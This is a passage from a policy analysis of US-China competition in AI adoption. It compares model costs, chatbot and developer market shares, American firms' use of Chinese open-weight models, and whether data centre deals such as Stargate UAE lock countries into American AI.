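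DeepSeek charged more for new input and less for everything else. The cost of a finished task is what matters to a customer, and DeepSeek's was lower on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. In September 2025, CAISI had found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Which side is cheaper can evidently change within months, and both have released newer models since.

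OpenAI's stronger models were well ahead. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on the same scale, which gives it more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. GLM-5.2 narrowed the gap in June, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled GPT-5.5 as an agent while costing roughly half as much to run. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 scored 42% against GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, although it came within about four points on graduate-level science questions.

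So a ministry that wants to summarise letters or answer questions about taxes may lose little by choosing the Chinese model. It would lose more if it wanted agents to write and maintain complicated software. The lag also matters for security. Barry, at the research group Epoch AI, measured a similar gap in hacking for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

### Consumers

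OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The available studies of web traffic and chatbot use also show American products far ahead in most countries.

In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the think tank RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) estimated visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot websites. The Chinese share rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1, but fell to about 7% by August 2025. Total traffic had more than tripled in 16 months, to nearly 8.2 billion visits a month, so Chinese sites could have gained visitors even as their share fell.

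Chinese sites did best in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China. They took more than 10% of visits in 30 countries and more than 20% in 11. Wang and Siler-Evans estimated that Chinese models cost a sixth to a quarter as much as their American rivals, but pointed out that most people use free versions, so the price difference doesn't affect them. They also doubted that embassies' promotion of AI does much to influence ordinary users, although China courts more governments than the United States does, and starts earlier. Conversable Economist's *US-China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) noted that the figures for website visits miss any organisation that downloads a model and runs it privately. They also leave out people who only use an app.

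Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated chatbot use in the second half of that year from anonymised data from its products, adjusted for each country's mix of devices. DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, according to AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*. Its share in Russia was about 43%, according to EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world*. American companies restrict their services in several of these countries, so many users there had little choice.

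Africa is a better test of OpenAI's claim that countries could still adopt either American or Chinese AI. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek use there was two to four times as high as in other regions, and attributed this to the app being free and to promotion by partners such as Huawei. In many places DeepSeek was also the default chatbot on Chinese phones. This gives some support to the idea that hardware influences which model people use, but a data centre doesn't put a chatbot in front of people as a phone does.

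Even a large share of an African market may amount to few people so far. In Ethiopia and Uganda, only 6.8% of working-age people used generative AI in late 2025. Most future users there had not yet chosen a chatbot, so OpenAI is right that the market is open.

### Developers

Chinese models are much more popular among people who build software. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reported that Alibaba's Qwen was the largest model family on Hugging Face in March 2026, with over 100,000 derivatives, or versions adapted by other people. According to Bot Mutiny, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models in the year before the House chairmen's report.

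Download counts are a poor measure of use. One download may come from a student who tries the model once and deletes it, or from a bank that uses it to serve millions of customers. Automated systems can also download the same files repeatedly. The counts cover only downloadable models, so they leave out ChatGPT and almost everything else that OpenAI sells.

OpenAI has done well when it has released open models. CAISI reported that, a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth of the downloads that R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth of those of OpenAI's gpt-oss. By that count, gpt-oss had about twice as many first-month downloads, or more, as R1, the Chinese model that had alarmed Washington. However, the best American open model placed only tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking that the chairmen consulted.

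Traffic through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch among more than 400 models, comes closer to measuring use. A study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% within a few months in 2025. That share covers only OpenRouter's traffic, though ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* treated it as a share of all AI use in the world. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to try different models, and its data exclude use by companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run their own copies of models. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models on the service, according to the ChinaTechNews story *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026).

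The 93% and the 41% can both be right because they measure different choices, often made by different people. Someone who wants a chatbot picks a familiar app, usually a free one, and does not care whether the weights are public. A developer answering a million customer questions a month cares about the cost of each answer and may want to retrain the model on company records. The same person can use ChatGPT at home and a Chinese model at work, or use a Chinese model through a company's help page without knowing it.

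### American companies

The House chairmen's report, published on November 20, 2026, shows how this happens without any deal between governments. Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China spent seven months examining three American companies, all of which provided documents and briefed the committees' staff.

- **Airbnb** runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
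- **Anysphere** makes the coding tool Cursor. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, which became public only after an outside developer worked it out.
- **DoorDash**, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their use of Chinese models does not appear in sales figures. Airbnb's guests are not counted as visitors to a Chinese website either. The three cases cannot show how common the practice is, and the chairmen describe them as illustrative. These companies have easy access to every American model and plenty of American data centres, but they still chose Chinese models for some of their work. The chairmen's explanation was that the models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the job (Smalley, 2026, *US companies'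 use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

The chairmen want the government to support American open-weight models and to keep Chinese ones out of federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. They compare the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually set aside $5 billion to remove. That comparison doesn't fit DoorDash's evidence well, because the company said it could switch most of its uses almost immediately, other than one model inside a larger system that could take up to six months to replace.

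Dependence on Chinese models could still grow. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Companies that build on those models might then have to pay for the next version or find another supplier.

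## Whether infrastructure deals decide which AI a country uses

A data centre deal can make it expensive for a country to change suppliers, but it mostly ties the country to the companies that supply the chips, the building and the cloud service. OpenAI's argument about China holds only if the deal also ties the country to the AI model.

### Where lock-in arises

Chips create the strongest technical tie, because switching from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips means adapting software written with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. But this ties a country only to Nvidia, whose chips can run both Qwen and OpenAI's models.

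Contracts can last for years. The owner of a large data centre often signs a long agreement with an electricity supplier, and cloud customers often promise to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount. These customers can still choose which AI model they use if the cloud company hosts several or just rents out chips, but a customer that has promised to buy from OpenAI has much less freedom until the contract ends.

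Data and staff skills may not tie a country closely to one AI supplier. Moving millions of records out of a cloud can be costly, but a ministry can usually run a new model where the records are already stored. But if it had paid OpenAI to retrain a closed model on those records, it would lose the retrained version when it left OpenAI. Developers can often switch quickly because many programs for running open models accept requests in OpenAI's format.

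Procurement rules can outweigh infrastructure deals. A government can ban Chinese models from its offices without having a data centre. The US can also set rules for buyers of American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a state-backed Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. Those conditions did not stop Humain from later working with a Chinese model developer.

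### A ministry changes its model

Suppose a labour ministry drafts replies to letters about benefits with an OpenAI model that runs in a data centre American companies built in the country. The ministry then decides to try Qwen, a Chinese model.

Its engineers download the weights and load them onto Nvidia chips rented in the same building. They connect the letter-writing program to the new model, rewrite its instructions and test it on a few hundred old letters. They also have to add their own filters against misuse and hijacking, which OpenAI used to provide, and check how the model handles politically sensitive subjects.

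| Layer | What changes | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Nothing | The owner keeps its income |
| Chips | Nothing | Nvidia keeps the sale, and Washington still controls future exports |
| Cloud | The ministry may rent more chips directly | The American cloud company may earn more |
| Model | Qwen replaces OpenAI's model | OpenAI loses its fees, and Alibaba gains a user but no money |
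| Application | New instructions and tests | The ministry pays for the work |
| Safeguards | The ministry runs its own | The ministry takes on the cost and the risk |

Alibaba's influence comes from the views it trained into the model and from the ministry's hope that the next version will also be free. The company cannot read the letters or switch the model off.

Whether the ministry can afford to switch depends mainly on its contract, not on the data centre. Suppose it pays OpenAI $1 million a year, while running Qwen would cost $600,000 a year plus a one-time moving cost of $200,000. The ministry would save $400,000 a year and recover the cost of moving in six months. But if it had committed to paying OpenAI $1 million a year for three more years, it would have to pay for both models, and switching would cost an extra $2 million over that time.

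The ministry would have a harder time if OpenAI ran the data centre, because it would need permission to load Qwen there. This could happen at OpenAI's Stargate UAE project, where G42 pays for the buildings while OpenAI and Oracle operate the data centre, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI commits to giant U.A.E. data center in global expansion*. A ministry in Abu Dhabi could probably rent chips elsewhere. But in a small country whose only advanced data centre was OpenAI's, a ministry might have to rent chips abroad or settle for a smaller model, so the infrastructure could decide which AI the government uses.

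### The comparison with Huawei

Huawei's telecom networks are an example of strong lock-in. Most operators first built 5G on top of their 4G networks, and the two worked together best when the same company made the equipment for both. An operator that already used Huawei's 4G radios therefore had a good reason to buy Huawei's 5G radios too.

Removing the equipment was slow and expensive because crews had to visit each site. In July 2020, the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It expected its restrictions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The American programme to replace Chinese equipment, mostly in small rural networks, needed about $5 billion, and Congress did not provide the full amount until December 2024.

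A model is much easier to replace, as DoorDash's evidence to Congress suggests. It is a set of files, and an operator can test a new model alongside the old one on the same chips. The Huawei comparison fits data centres and chips much better, since replacing 35,000 Nvidia chips with Ascend ones would mean buying new hardware and adapting the software. Early American deals may therefore keep Huawei's chips out of a country for years without keeping Qwen out.

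Models could become harder to replace as agents take on more work. A tax office that has tested hundreds of automated tasks with one model would have to retest them all to switch to another. But the difficulty of switching would depend on how much the office relied on the model, not on who built the data centre.

### American data centres in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates was the first country to join OpenAI for Countries. In *Introducing Stargate UAE* (May 2025), OpenAI promised a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and said the UAE would become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. The UAE would match each dollar it put into the Abu Dhabi project with a dollar for American AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025).

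Building Stargate UAE has taken longer than signing the deal. In late October 2026, its first 200 megawatts were still expected to start running later that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The project is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that the government was redesigning the campus after the Iran war. Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) reported that smaller, fortified sites would replace the single campus.

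OpenAI's user base in the UAE tripled in the year to November 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi firm named OpenAI partner*. The data centre had not yet opened, so it could not have caused this growth, though publicity around the deal may have helped.

*OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four more deals that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026. One covers a system that helps officials check applications for permits and certificates against the emirate's rules. The system already handles food imports, and officials still make the final decisions. Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor, will use OpenAI's models to analyse investments. Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, signed a five-year agreement to bring the models to government, businesses and schools.

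The permit system runs on chips inside the UAE, so local computing power probably helps OpenAI win government work that involves sensitive files. But the five-year agreement locks the UAE in more directly than the data centre does, because it covers the models themselves. The UAE may also become a part-owner of OpenAI. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that funds in the region were discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for the company.

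In September 2025, four months after the Stargate announcement, Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan et al., 2025) gives technical reasons for the choice. Qwen2.5-32B was small enough for quick experiments, and Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, so the team could measure what its own training added. The team ran the finished system on processors from Cerebras, an American company.

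The university replaced Qwen within about four months. In January 2026 it released a larger version, built on its own base model, that it called "fully sovereign", according to MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026). Few institutions can train their own base model, but this case suggests that building on a Chinese model need not create lasting dependence either.

Saudi Arabia combined American hardware with a Chinese model more openly. The Saudi company Humain planned to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. In September 2026 it announced humain-m3, an Arabic model based on MiniMax-M3, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Humain-m3 has 428 billion parameters and was trained further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic, according to GDN Online. Humain commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it, so MiniMax worked as a contractor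 as well as providing the free model it was based on. Humain first released humain-m3 as a research preview. The company also has its own family of Arabic models, ALLAM.

### Licences and training without a data centre

Some OpenAI for Countries deals don't involve a data centre. In May 2026, Malta agreed to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot. They may get used to it, but they can still use DeepSeek.

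Chile's agreement commits it to even less. Its science minister signed a memorandum with OpenAI in November 2026 to explore using AI for the ministry's paperwork, train civil servants and help start-ups. A joint team will work out the details later. The memorandum is non-binding and includes no investment or purchase, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*. Chile could start using Qwen without breaking the agreement.

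These deals may win users for OpenAI, particularly in Malta. If they do, that will be evidence that subsidies and training attract users, and it will weaken the case that OpenAI needs to build data centres abroad to compete with Chinese models.

### Asian countries that mix suppliers

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. Its government also agreed that year to a "data center valley" project involving Nvidia and valued at up to $10 billion. Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Kazakh researchers built the KAZ-LLM language model on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, but they released it in 2024, before either bloc existed.

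Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica, but in November 2025 its national AI programme, AI Singapore, released a Qwen-based version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Earlier versions used models from Meta and Google. Singapore had good access to American technology and close ties to American companies, but still added a Chinese model when it found one useful.

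In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day without explanation. The announcement came days after Washington warned about Ascend chips, and American pressure may well have caused the retreat, though the timing alone does not prove it. A government's engineers can download Qwen in an afternoon, but the government can hardly install thousands of Huawei processors unnoticed.

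### How much a few cases can prove

The Saudi and Emirati models show that American chips and data centre deals do not necessarily stop a country's developers from building on Chinese AI.

The cases provide much less evidence about Altman's modest claim that American infrastructure makes the use of American products "marginally more likely". Testing that claim would require comparing similar countries with and without data centre deals, and measuring use before and after the data centres open, including use of models that companies run privately. Stargate UAE is too new for such a test.

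Governments that sign with OpenAI probably do so because their people and companies already like ChatGPT, so high use after a deal would not show that the deal caused it. But news coverage understates ChatGPT's use relative to Qwen's, because a national model built on Qwen makes headlines and thousands of civil servants using ChatGPT do not.

### China's loans and the coercion claim

Lehane told the White House in 2025 that China would use the Belt and Road Initiative to coerce countries into adopting its AI. There is good evidence that China funds AI projects abroad. ABC News reported that AidData, a research lab at the American university William & Mary, found official Chinese grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana and Bangladesh were among the top recipients.

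Offering a loan is not coercion, although a heavily indebted government may find it hard to refuse a lender's next request. Kazakhstan borders China and takes part in the Belt and Road Initiative, but it still joined Pax Silica and signed a deal involving Nvidia. None of the cases here includes a known Chinese threat to punish a country for choosing American AI. Lehane's claim therefore remains unsupported, although China could make such threats in private.

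Washington has put the most explicit public pressure on Kazakhstan. In September 2026, Kazakhstan was the only country in both groupings, and the United States was signalling that Kazakhstan might have to choose between them, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*.

### What analysts expect

Analysts who think infrastructure matters a great deal usually base their case on dependence or standards. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Associated Press that aligning with Washington may be vital for Britain and Germany, which need American data centres and chips and have no leading models of their own. They said the two countries' access to advanced AI depends on "the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official,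 and Jim Mitre of RAND argue that building the best model first is not enough, and that shaping the global AI ecosystem is a separate race. Their argument gives Washington a reason to promote American AI abroad, but a popular open model could serve that purpose as well as a data centre.

Chen Jing, a Chinese analyst at the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, has made a similar argument about models. Chen told the state-run Global Times that the Saudi project marked a shift from selling products to exporting technical standards (Liu, 2026, *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*). If Chen is right, counting data centres would understate China's influence. But MBZUAI's quick move away from Qwen is a reason to doubt that this influence will last.

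Other analysts think practical benefits decide which AI a country uses. ITIF argued in its advice to the Commerce Department that countries choose partners for capital, capability, reliability and security, and that China already offers partnerships on those terms. It warned that asking countries to be customers of either the United States or China pushes them towards building their own AI and shutting out foreign companies. Alberto Lemma of the think tank ODI Global said China's open-source approach lets countries rely less on the United States. The Gulf cases fit these explanations fairly well. Humain wanted a good Arabic model and MBZUAI wanted a convenient base for research, and both could use a Chinese model on American hardware.

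Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution focuses more on bargaining power. In April 2026, he told a House committee that China was pursuing every layer of AI, from chips to applications (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). He later told the Associated Press that Beijing needs to court other countries because it is still building a coalition, while Washington already has a strong network of allies. This gives what he calls "swing countries" more bargaining power. A government can use an offer from one side to get better terms from the other, but it loses that advantage once it commits.

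Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said many countries don't want to pick a side because the American and Chinese stacks each have advantages and disadvantages. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said her country should be able to belong to both groups and "choose the best system". Japan is much closer to the United States, but Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects it to accept cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

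The State Department could make this kind of hedging harder by acting on its statement that Pax Silica partners cannot also take a substantial part in rival initiatives. Singapore, which has been considering joining WAICO, and Kazakhstan would have to take that seriously because both want American chips. But the statement covers only initiatives, and a company does not join one by downloading Qwen. Washington could go further and make chip exports conditional on keeping Chinese models out of the data centres that use the chips. If Washington could enforce it, that condition would tie the model to the infrastructure much more tightly than today's technology does.
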